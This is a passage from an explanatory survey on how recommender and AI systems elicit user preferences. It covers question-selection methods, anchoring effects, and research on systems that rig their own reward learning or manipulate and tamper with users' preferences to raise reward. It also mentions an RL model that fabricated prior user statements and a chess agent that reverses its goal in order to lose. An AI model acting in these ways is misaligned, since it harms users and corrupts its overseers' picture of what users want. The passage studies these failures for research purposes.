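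The paper presents information gain as the main way to choose questions, here meaning the expected fall in uncertainty about all the features not yet asked about. But the team tried four rules for each domain and kept the one that did best on validation data. Information gain did best in only one of the four domains. In the other three, the best rule was either to ask about the most uncertain feature or to pick a feature at random, with more uncertain features more likely to be picked.

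The tests used PrefDisco's problems and simulated users. Each user cared about only two to four features, and every method that asked questions could ask five. The table scales each method's score so that 0 is the score of a generic answer and 100 is the oracle score.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
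| Language model trained for general conversation | 5 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

In the paper's main comparison, CAPE scored 80.8 and reinforcement learning scored 68.5. Both methods had access to the same preference profiles, so the difference reflects how they learned from them. CAPE learned from every preference separately. The reinforcement learner, an eight-billion-parameter language model, received a single reward at the end of each conversation and had to infer which questions had helped. With 20 features and five questions, there are 1.86 million possible question sequences. On mathematics problems, the reinforcement learner ended up asking every user the same questions, and with more cooperative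 simulated users it also made up statements that users had supposedly made earlier.

The population average is a better baseline for measuring the value of asking, because both methods asked five questions. It gives every user the typical preferences for the task, and it scored 75.5 without asking anything. The better method gained 5.3 points over this baseline by asking each user five questions, while the reinforcement learner scored below it on average.

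Choosing questions well helped even less. After five questions, CAPE's adaptive choice had closed 24% of the gap and random choice had closed 21%, but random choice caught up with one more question. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, random choice scored only 0.01 below the best rule in each domain, while scores varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between repeated trials. When the team removed the learned correlations, however, asking barely improved on the population average, so most of the benefit of asking came from what CAPE inferred from the answers.

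The 2016 restaurant study showed a similar pattern, but choosing questions carefully can still be useful. CAPE had only 15 features to choose from, so five random questions covered a third of them. An app with a thousand restaurants can't rely on random questions in the same way, and the CAPE team expects careful planning to matter more when a system can ask only a small fraction of the possible questions.

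Unusual users may also gain more than the average, since they lose most from being treated as typical. The correlations still need to be checked on real people. Language models generated the personas and their preferences, so CAPE may have learned which preferences those models tend to combine.

### A first guess without earlier users

CAPE needs complete profiles from earlier users, and a newly launched service has none. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead get a prior from a language model's general knowledge. They ask the model for trade-offs that people can put in everyday terms, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. Asking directly for the numbers in a taste vector would make little sense, because they have no natural units.

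If the model's reply is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, and a train that takes 20 minutes less can cost 10 francs more and still be just as attractive. The system converts such trade-offs into the coefficients β of a standard choice model, in which the probability of choosing option j is

exp(β · xⱼ) / sum of exp(β · x) over all the options

It places a Gaussian prior around these coefficients and updates it with Bayes' theorem as the user makes choices.

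The team tested the method on seven data sets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before observing any of a new user's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior centred on zero. The largest gain slightly overstates the improvement, because the zero-centred prior did worse than guessing on that data set. The advantage also faded quickly, and on three of the seven data sets a single observed choice eliminated it.

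Arcanjo and colleagues also compared their language model's prior with priors fitted to surveys of different sizes. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, it performed as well as a prior fitted to a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about six people, except for beer, where it matched one of about 65. It is therefore useful for a service's first few dozen users, after which their own data make a better prior.

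Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than of the person. On four of the seven data sets, the model was slightly more accurate without the user's age, income and other details. A restaurant app could therefore use a language model to estimate how much visitors in general would pay for a shorter walk, without first collecting personal data.

The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were much worse, which matters because an app that overestimates the accuracy of its first guess will ask too few questions. On the Swiss travel data, the team had to widen the model's stated ranges about sixteenfold before the prior learned from new choices as fast as a simple prior of fixed width.

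### A stopping rule that depends on the answers

*VISTA* uses a neural network to estimate a person's values, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from their answers so far. Unlike in the linear Gaussian model, the uncertainty depends on what the person answered, so *VISTA* can identify which users need more questions.

To choose a question, VISTA draws 64 plausible value profiles from this posterior and estimates how much each possible question would reveal about the answers it is meant to predict. This estimate is closer to the value of information than ordinary information gain is. VISTA stops asking when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. The team chose that fraction using a separate group of respondents.

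On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions and achieved 93.5% of the gain in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would give. The standard adaptive test stopped after 6.7 questions and achieved 31.2% of the gain, or 42.2% with its most favourable threshold. VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, where it asked roughly a quarter of the 33 available questions and achieved 62.5% of the gain.

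These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. VISTA's lead over the standard test at its best threshold (93.5% against 42.2%) amounted to 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, even a complete questionnaire would improve predictions by only about three points.

The stopping rule also doesn't account for the burden of answering questions. On the World Values Survey, the six or so questions after the second raised the share of the gain from 70.1% to 93.5%, an average of less than four points each. People who have agreed to take a survey may not mind the extra questions, but an app whose users are hungry and likely to leave has good reason to stop after two.

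## Can people's answers be relied on, and does asking change them?

The methods described so far treat an answer as evidence of the visitor's existing tastes. This works only if people know roughly what they will enjoy, and if the way the app asks doesn't change their answers. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with films and television.

### How well people predict their own ratings

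From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed members film titles on its homepage and asked whether they had seen them. Members who hadn't seen a film could guess how many stars they would give it and say how sure they were. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) made the answers public. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the guesses with the ratings those members later entered.

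The question appeared 3.0 million times, and members left 98.8% of these prompts unanswered. They still made 26,020 guesses about films they said they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

The team compared these guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of models it trained on up to 33 million ratings. One model used matrix factorisation, another predicted a rating from the member's ratings of similar films, and a third combined every available prediction with facts about the film and the member.

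| Prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's guess | .69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | .59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | .56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | .54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | .34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members might have done well just by knowing which films have a good reputation and how generously they rate, so the team subtracted what the film's and the member's averages would predict. The guesses correlated .63 with what remained, compared with .47 for the best model's predictions.

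Adding the guess to the combined model cut its mean squared error by 26%, from 0.921 to 0.685. The typical error fell by 14%, from about 0.96 to 0.83 stars. Adding members' level of certainty made almost no further difference.

The team also summarised each member's earlier guesses about other films, giving more weight to those about similar films, and found no detectable improvement. But MovieLens already had a long record for most of these members, and even those who had only just joined had typically rated about a hundred films. A new user's first answer could still help an app predict many others, because the app has no such record yet. The result does suggest saving a question for the restaurants at the top of the final list, because the visitor may know something about them that the map doesn't show.

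### Where the models caught up

The members' advantage was smaller for films with many ratings, and it disappeared in one group of 238 guesses. These guesses were about films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier, typically more than four years earlier. The guesses correlated .67 with the old ratings, compared with .70 for matrix factorisation and .73 for the similar-films model. The models had plenty of data because most of these films were old and popular, and the members were among the site's heaviest users.

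Members had already rated the forgotten films before they guessed, so the correlation of .67 can't come from members choosing ratings to match their guesses. It therefore shows that guesses contain real information about taste, although a faint memory of the film may have helped.

The models also ranked films nearly as well as the members did. The table shows members ahead by five to eight percentage points, but only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films, and the differences between members and the trained models are not statistically significant. When at least 90 days separated the guess from the rating, the trained models ranked films better than the members did, though that comparison included only 27 members.

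A restaurant app has no data on a new visitor, which should favour asking questions. But the visitor's answers may be less reliable than a film fan's, because film fans have seen trailers and know the actors, while the visitor may have only a photo and a two-line description of each restaurant.

### Which guesses could the study check?

Members rated only 2.1% of the films they had made guesses about, and these were not a random sample. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one star, since people mostly watch what they expect to like. The study therefore has little direct evidence on whether members correctly identified films they would have hated.

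Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to correct for this by giving extra weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones. Among films with at least 195 earlier ratings, the guesses then correlated .75 with later ratings, compared with .53 for matrix factorisation. The correction assumes that, among guesses with the same recorded characteristics, whether a member rates a film doesn't depend on how much they liked it. That would be wrong if people who stop watching a film because they dislike it don't rate it.

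The correction also covers only the guesses that members chose to make. Members who ignored the prompts may have had less idea of what they would like, so an app that made its questions compulsory might get worse answers from them.

### Should a system trust words or clicks?

The MovieLens study compares two statements by the same person on the same scale, so it can't settle the older disagreement over whether people's words or their behaviour are better evidence of what they want.

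Psychologists have good reasons to doubt people's predictions of what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* summarises research showing that people misjudge how their liking will change with repeated exposure, and overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to events. In one experiment, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event itself, although they believed the opposite. Collaborative filtering also uses other people's reactions to predict what someone will like. Still, the average MovieLens guess was only 0.02 stars away from the later rating, so people don't overestimate everything, though the members who were most certain tended to be too optimistic.

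Economists have traditionally relied on what people do rather than what they say, following the theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. Amartya Sen objected in a 1977 essay, "Rational Fools", that this theory uses a single ranking to describe what people choose, what is good for them and what they think they ought to do, although these can differ. A visitor might book a quiet restaurant because a friend is hard of hearing, even if they would have had more fun at a noisy one. The app logs only the booking, so the model infers that the visitor likes quiet restaurants.

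Clicks can also reflect impulses that people regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and may keep scrolling just as people keep eating crisps they no longer want. A platform that measures only behaviour can't tell which system is in control. Engagement may rise because the content has improved or because users are acting more on impulse.

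Suppose the visitor values a minute of their time at 1 unit and spends a minute on each restaurant photo. With a plain feed, the visitor looks at five photos worth 1.5 units each, a net gain of 2.5. A more tempting feed keeps them looking at twenty photos worth only 0.9 each, a net loss of 2. Viewing time has quadrupled, but the visitor would have been better off not opening the app. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, this can happen just because the platform has the wrong model of how people make choices, even if its profits don't conflict with the user's interests.

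Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, makes a related argument about authenticity, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (what people spontaneously want) and second-order desires (what they want to want). A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Brown argues that people are authentic partly to the extent that they act on desires they endorse, and that recommenders make this harder by relying on behaviour that reveals little about which desires those are.

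Brown cites a simplified formula for ranking social media posts. It weights the probability of a like by 1, a comment by 3 and a share by 10, adds points for viewing time, and subtracts points for clickbait and other low-quality content. The deductions show that such systems don't maximise engagement alone. But the formula has no term for whether the user will be glad to have seen the post.

Asking can supply this missing evidence. For example, a visitor can tell the app that they are trying to drink less, which a history of bar visits would not show. But people may also describe how they would like to eat rather than what they enjoy, and then be disappointed by a salad bar. On balance, an app should trust what users say about their goals and limits more than their behaviour, because only users can set those goals and limits. The safest way to predict enjoyment is to combine users' answers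 with their behaviour and check both against what they say after dinner.

Brown also sees a benefit in being asked. In one of the paper's examples, a colleague asks an unhappy lawyer whether she always saw herself working as one. She comes to want to be a painter only by thinking about the question, so being asked helped to create her preference.

### Preferences that people form while answering

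Psychologists use the term "constructed preferences" for preferences that people work out when asked, rather than retrieve from memory. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic bases the idea on failures of "procedure invariance", the principle that two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking.

The best-known failure comes from an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The risky bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

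People chose between a safe bet and a risky one, and picked each about equally often. But when they had to set the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the risky one. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the risky one higher.

Slovic attributes the reversals to the form of the answer, which directs attention. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. When choosing, they pay more attention to the odds. In a later study, replacing money with prizes such as a dinner for two cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts.

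David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit preference reversals, with real incentives and controls for thirteen possible flaws, but still found them. Two later teams eliminated the reversals by using markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can apparently learn to be consistent, but a new user of the restaurant app answers each question only once and gets no feedback until they eat at a recommended restaurant.

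The app can also ask for either a rating or a choice between two restaurants. A visitor may think about quality when rating restaurant A and the cheap canteen, and give A more stars, but think about the bill when picking one for tonight, and choose the canteen. No experiment described here has tested this with restaurants. If it happens, and a system uses both kinds of answer to estimate one taste vector, its estimate will depend on which kind it asks for first or most often.

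People do seem to have some lasting tastes. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart, the two ratings correlated .86 and were identical 49% of the time. Guesses about the same unseen film, made at least thirty days apart, correlated .80. Such consistency is hard to explain if people invent each answer from nothing. But the members used the same star scale both times, and the gamblers might also have repeated their prices if asked again. The MovieLens figures therefore don't show whether a different method would have produced the same ranking.

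A preference formed during a decision may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were deciding but returned to their original levels within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. A new user may sincerely want what they have just talked themselves into, but it would be a mistake for the system to store that answer as a permanent taste.

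### Displayed predictions pull ratings towards them

Many services show a predicted rating next to each item. This number can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little when making their own judgement. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested this by asking people to re-rate films. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the system showed a "prediction" one point above or below the earlier rating, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

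People in that experiment were recalling films they had seen some time before, so they might have used the number to fill gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed this possibility in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) by showing 206 people the same episode of a little-known television comedy and asking them to rate it out of five stars immediately afterwards. Most participants also saw what looked like a personal prediction, but the team had set it in advance to either 1.5 or 4.5 stars.

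| How participants saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw a high predicted rating before watching gave ratings 0.70 stars higher, on average, than people who saw a low one. That is 23% of the three-star difference between the two predictions. The control group, which saw no prediction, gave an average of 3.22 stars. Low predictions lowered ratings more clearly than high predictions raised them.

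Showing people the number before the episode rather than after it made no significant difference. The team concludes that the anchor probably affects people while they are working out their answer, not while they are watching. A number that people see after an episode can't have changed how much they laughed, so it may have changed what they reported without changing how much they enjoyed the episode.

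When the researchers told participants that the system was still being tested, the difference shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant. They take this as evidence that people respond to how reliable a system seems as well as to the number itself. That is plausible, but the first experiment is too small to establish it, because the two effects differ by 0.45 stars with a standard error of about 0.35.

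The team ran two further experiments. In one, they shifted some of a working recommender's predictions for television shows up or down by 1.5 stars. In the other, they used jokes and several sizes of shift. The later journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was and grew in proportion to the size of the shift. Any error in a prediction, however small, therefore distorts ratings to some degree.

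The same team later tried to remove the effect by changing how ratings were displayed. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, graphical displays produced less bias than numbers did, but no display removed it completely. According to the Carlson business school's profile of *Shawn Curley*, one of the researchers, each extra star in a song's recommendation also raised what people would pay for it by 10–15%. A company that profits from such purchases therefore has a reason to inflate its predictions.

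Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If people's ratings move 23% of the way towards the prediction they are shown, every error shrinks by 23% and the mean squared error by 41%, although the predictions are no better. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* adds that the distorted ratings, once fed back into the system, make later recommendations worse.

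### Earlier answers can be anchors too

A person's own previous answer may act as an anchor even if the service displays no prediction. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) examined ratings from MovieLens and a smaller site, WikiLens, and found that people tend to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because people may look up several favourites in a row. A proper test would show people the same items in random order.

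The order of questions could matter to the restaurant app because it asks only a few at the start. If the first question is about the best restaurant in town, the next restaurant may seem poor by comparison, or may benefit from the visitor's good mood. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating a rating as a single well-defined quantity, because it can change with the wording of the question, the person's mood, the available points of comparison and the delay since the experience.

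### Does asking about something make people choose it?

Marketing researchers have found that asking people about their intentions can change what they do, which they call the "mere-measurement effect". A field experiment on MovieLens allows a closely related test, although its survey asked members how much they expected to like a film rather than whether they intended to watch it.

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for each user. They sorted these into sets of three with similar predictions and randomly assigned one film from each set to each of three groups. The site could recommend and ask about films in the first group, could only ask about films in the second, and did neither for films in the third. The main analysis covered 1,006 people over about six months.

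Under the team's stricter measure, a film counted as watched only if the user reported a recent viewing or had previously marked it as unseen. By that measure, people watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Letting the site ask about films raised this to 1.4%, and letting it recommend them too raised it to 3.2%. Under a looser measure, which counted any new rating, the effect of asking was 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.2. The stricter figure is more convincing, because a survey about films may remind people to rate ones they saw long ago.

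Asking people about a film therefore seems to have a small but real effect on what they watch. The simplest explanation is that the question reminds them the film exists. The effect doesn't show that their tastes have changed. In a restaurant app, it would still favour the places the app happens to ask about, and a visitor with three free evenings can't try many others.

Recommendations had a larger effect on viewing. To find out whether they worked by changing what people expected, the team asked about the same films before and after recommending some of them. On average, a recommendation did not change how sure people were or how close their expectation was to the site's prediction. Only people who had been unsure moved towards the prediction, and even for the least certain the estimated shift was about 0.05 stars.

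Aridor and colleagues point out that the test is conservative. It leaves out anyone who watched the film straight away because of the recommendation, and their expectations may have changed most. Even so, a shift this small is weak evidence that recommendations work mainly by changing expected ratings.

People were also much more likely to open a film's information page after a recommendation, with the rate rising 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%. Someone who learns from the page that a favourite director made the film has a good reason to change their expectation, unlike someone who raises a rating because of a made-up number. An experiment that measures only the change can't distinguish the two cases.

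### What this means for the taste vector

The model in the earlier sections treats an answer as v · u plus random noise, where u is the visitor's taste vector and v describes the restaurant. The experiments suggest adding another term:

answer = v · u + b + noise

Here b is the effect of how the app asked, including the wording, the order and anything on the screen. Random noise tends to cancel out over many answers, but b doesn't if it usually shifts them in the same direction. More data then reduces the uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

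Suppose the visitor is neutral about high prices, so their true price taste is 0, but attractive photos raise every answer about an expensive restaurant by 0.5. The app starts from its usual estimate of −0.4 with a variance of 1. After five answers about restaurants like A, the linear model estimates the price taste at 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the error is no larger than the standard deviation. After fifty answers, the estimate is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the model now gives the true value very little probability.

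A constant b does less harm than one that varies between restaurants. If the app's friendly tone makes the visitor more positive about every restaurant by the same amount, the user bias can absorb the effect and the ranking stays the same. But if the photos flatter only expensive restaurants, the ranking changes.

Anchoring causes a different error because b then depends on the app's own prediction. In the worked example, the app predicted −0.8 for restaurant A and the visitor answered +1, which raised the price estimate from −0.4 to 0.32. Suppose the app asks for an answer on a scale and shows its prediction, and this moves the visitor's answer 23% of the way towards the prediction. The visitor then answers about 0.58, and the estimate rises only to 0.15. The variance still falls to 0.2, as if the prediction had not influenced the answer. Anchoring harms visitors with unusual tastes most,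 because their honest answers are furthest from the predictions.

The model also can't correct for any effect of question order on people's answers, because its updates give the same result whatever order the answers arrive in. Two visitors with identical tastes could therefore end up with different vectors if the app asked them the same questions in a different order. Randomising the order would turn some of this bias into noise, but would leave less freedom to choose the most useful question first. Hiding predictions until people have answered would remove one source of anchoring. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* also tested an algorithm that adjusts ratings already known to be biased, but this requires knowing which predictions each user saw.

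These corrections assume that a fixed u exists. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that matrix factorisation and many other methods assume preferences never change, so any influence on users is a side effect that the algorithm doesn't represent. Constructed preferences are a further problem because they depend on the question, which leaves no neutral version for the system to recover. The app's designers therefore have to decide what the taste vector should predict. The enjoyment a visitor reports the morning after dinner, with no predicted rating on the screen, is a better target than their response to a photo the evening before.

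## When does a system gain by steering the user's preferences?

The photos in the last example raised the visitor's answers about expensive restaurants by accident. Suppose the app earns a commission on each booking, and expensive restaurants pay more. The photos affect the visitor's answers as before, but now they also bring in money, so any process that adjusts the app to raise its income will tend to keep them.

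### What counts as manipulation?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as a plan for reaching some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm means they end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

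Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, because guilt trips work without being hidden. A visitor who reads "The chef will be so disappointed if you cancel" can see that the message is meant to stop them cancelling and still keep the booking. Harm isn't a reliable test either. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because opting out takes effort, and many people would call that a good result.

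Under a workable definition, a recommender manipulates users if it changes what they believe, want or do because the change raises its reward, and does so by bypassing their judgement. Influence alone does not meet this definition. For example, asking about a film in the MovieLens experiment made people slightly more likely to watch it, but that was a side effect of the question.

Manipulation requires learned behaviour that acts on an incentive. A system with the incentive may not learn that behaviour, either because it has too little data or training to discover that influencing users improves its results, or because it learns another strategy that works reasonably well. Researchers can often find an incentive by examining a system's design, but they have to examine what the system learned to show that it acts on the incentive.

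### How choosing a question can choose the goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Its example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. The answer gives the child one of two reward functions, or rules for scoring outcomes. One rewards becoming a banker and the other rewards becoming a doctor. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child expects a reward of 10 with the banker function and 1 with the doctor function.

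Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Decides the goal | Riggable |
| Each says either with probability ½, independently | Changes the goal only when they disagree, and not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
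| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with probability ½ each | None | Uninfluenceable |

In the first case, a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues define riggability in terms of the average goal. Let π be a policy for choosing questions, h a complete history of questions and answers, and P(R | h) the probability that the learner assigns to reward function R after that history. The expected goal is

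sum over h of P(h | π) × [ sum over R of P(R | h) × R ]

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the conversation onwards, this average is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

Uninfluenceable learning has to meet a stricter condition. Some fact about the world, μ, must determine how likely each goal is to be the right one, so that

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

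Questions then only provide evidence about which world the learner is in. The example of the independent parents does not meet this condition. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain that banking is the right goal, while asking the father makes the child certain that the right goal is medicine. If the right goal were a fact about that world, these conclusions could not both be true.

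Even unriggable learning can go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can reverse its goal, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, the probability that its goal is a win for white remains ½, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses its goal and throws the game.

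Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goal after every history. The two processes therefore favour the same behaviour.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because the matching goals can be strange. For the independent parents, if both say "banker", the goal becomes 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, which neither parent asked for.

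The restaurant app could face the same choice as the child. It might ask "Would you like to make tonight special?" or "Do you want to keep the bill down?" Suppose 90% of visitors would honestly say yes to either question. The app takes a yes to the first, or a no to the second, as settling that the visitor wants fine dining. It takes the opposite answers as settling that they want good value. Its choice of question therefore largely determines which goal it serves. If serving the fine-dining goal earns the app 10 and serving the good-value goal earns it 1, the app earns an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 by asking the first question and 1.9 by asking the second.

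Correct Bayesian updating prevents this. If the app accounted for almost everyone saying yes to both questions, neither answer would change its estimate much. More generally, the average of the possible posteriors equals the prior, whichever question the app asks. In the worked example, the app's estimate of the visitor's price taste starts at −0.4. The updated estimate is still −0.4 when averaged over all the answers about restaurant A that are possible under its model.

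The guarantee fails if the model leaves out an effect of the question. If photos add 0.5 to the answer and the model doesn't account for this, the average updated estimate rises to −0.2. The predicted affinity for restaurant B rises by 0.4 on average, although the visitor won't enjoy dinner there any more than before. A question selector trained to maximise predicted affinity would therefore learn to show the photos.

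### Pointless questions and missing ones

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, with money (the banker's reward) on one side of the starting point and a stethoscope (the doctor's) on the other. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one test, the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent learned to go to the mother, get her answer and return for the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have given 9.9, but the banker goal became certain only once the mother had answered.

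In another test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, it gave each goal a probability of ½, so collecting the money was worth 4.9 by its own measure. Collecting the money scored −0.1 by the correct goal, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

An onboarding interview could go wrong in the same two ways. The app might ask a question that users are sure to answer yes to, just to record the yes, or it might never ask about budget because the answer would rule out its most profitable recommendations.

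A riggable learner may even accept a loss that is certain under every goal. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whether the right career is banker or doctor. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal learner never accepts such a loss if its learning is unriggable.

Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would have said, whether or not the agent asked her. The restaurant app could aim for the tastes a visitor would have reported in a standard questionnaire. It could still ask other questions, but it would use the answers only as evidence of what the visitor would have said in that questionnaire.

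The remedy requires a fair default, which somebody has to choose, and a model that can predict answers to questions the app never asked. It also conflicts with letting people change their minds. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable. A restaurant app that ignored later corrections would be harder to rig but worse for its users.

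### Which designs have the incentive?

A system that chooses questions only to gain information doesn't benefit from getting one answer rather than another. In the linear Gaussian model, information gain doesn't depend on the answer, so a yes to fine dining provides as much information as a no.

This protection depends on calculating the gain from a model in which questions don't change the user. If a company instead trained its question selector on how accurately the app predicted people's later choices, the selector could also raise its score by making people more predictable. Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention predictability as a possible reason for recommenders to influence users, since it can help increase engagement.

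A myopic bandit, which maximises only the next click, gains nothing from changing users' tastes for later. But it can still gain from influence that works immediately, such as a photo that makes an expensive restaurant tempting before the visitor taps. It can also do lasting damage without gaining from it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which increases engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. In this example, a system that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that looks further ahead does not.

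Researchers disagree over whether to call this an incentive to influence. Under the 2024 paper's definition, an objective creates such an incentive if every optimal policy changes how the user's preferences develop, compared with a policy of doing nothing. Clickbait meets that definition. A narrower definition requires the system's reward to depend on the changed preferences, which excludes clickbait because the bandit is rewarded for the click before the user loses trust. The narrower definition is better for identifying manipulation, but the broader one also covers harm that a designer should care about.

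The incentive to change users' tastes is clearest in long-horizon reinforcement learning, which counts the later rewards those changes bring. In another example from the 2024 paper, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each further exposure scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps.

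Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of problems in which the user's preferences can change only once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influencing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the system sacrifices reward only once to persuade the user and the gains keep accumulating afterwards.

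The restaurant app might lose 3 euros in commission at first by pushing tasting menus, then earn an extra 50 cents on every later visit. Steering would be profitable only if the user made more than six later visits. The app would therefore gain by steering a resident who eats out every week, but not a tourist staying three nights.

Choosing the right horizon, the period over which the system optimises, cannot remove the incentive to steer users' preferences. A longer horizon gives the system time to influence users in more ways and to benefit from more of them, but it also reveals harms such as lost trust. According to the 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

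### User tampering

With riggable learning, a system changes its record of what somebody wants. A recommender could also change the person's opinions or interests to increase long-term engagement, a possibility that Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show how a recommender system's decisions affect its reward. One path, the one designers intend, runs from a recommendation to a click to the reward. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's hidden interests, then to later clicks and later rewards. The diagram has to include hidden interests because two people with the same record of clicks may respond differently to the next article.

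Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's preferences. They say a system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

This second definition separates having an incentive from acting on it, but it would also include some harmless behaviour. For example, a music service that gradually introduces a curious listener to jazz, so that they come to enjoy it, makes different choices from a service that treats tastes as fixed.

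The paper then tests a simulated recommender of political articles. The system showed each simulated user 30 articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each one. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research into polarisation on social media.

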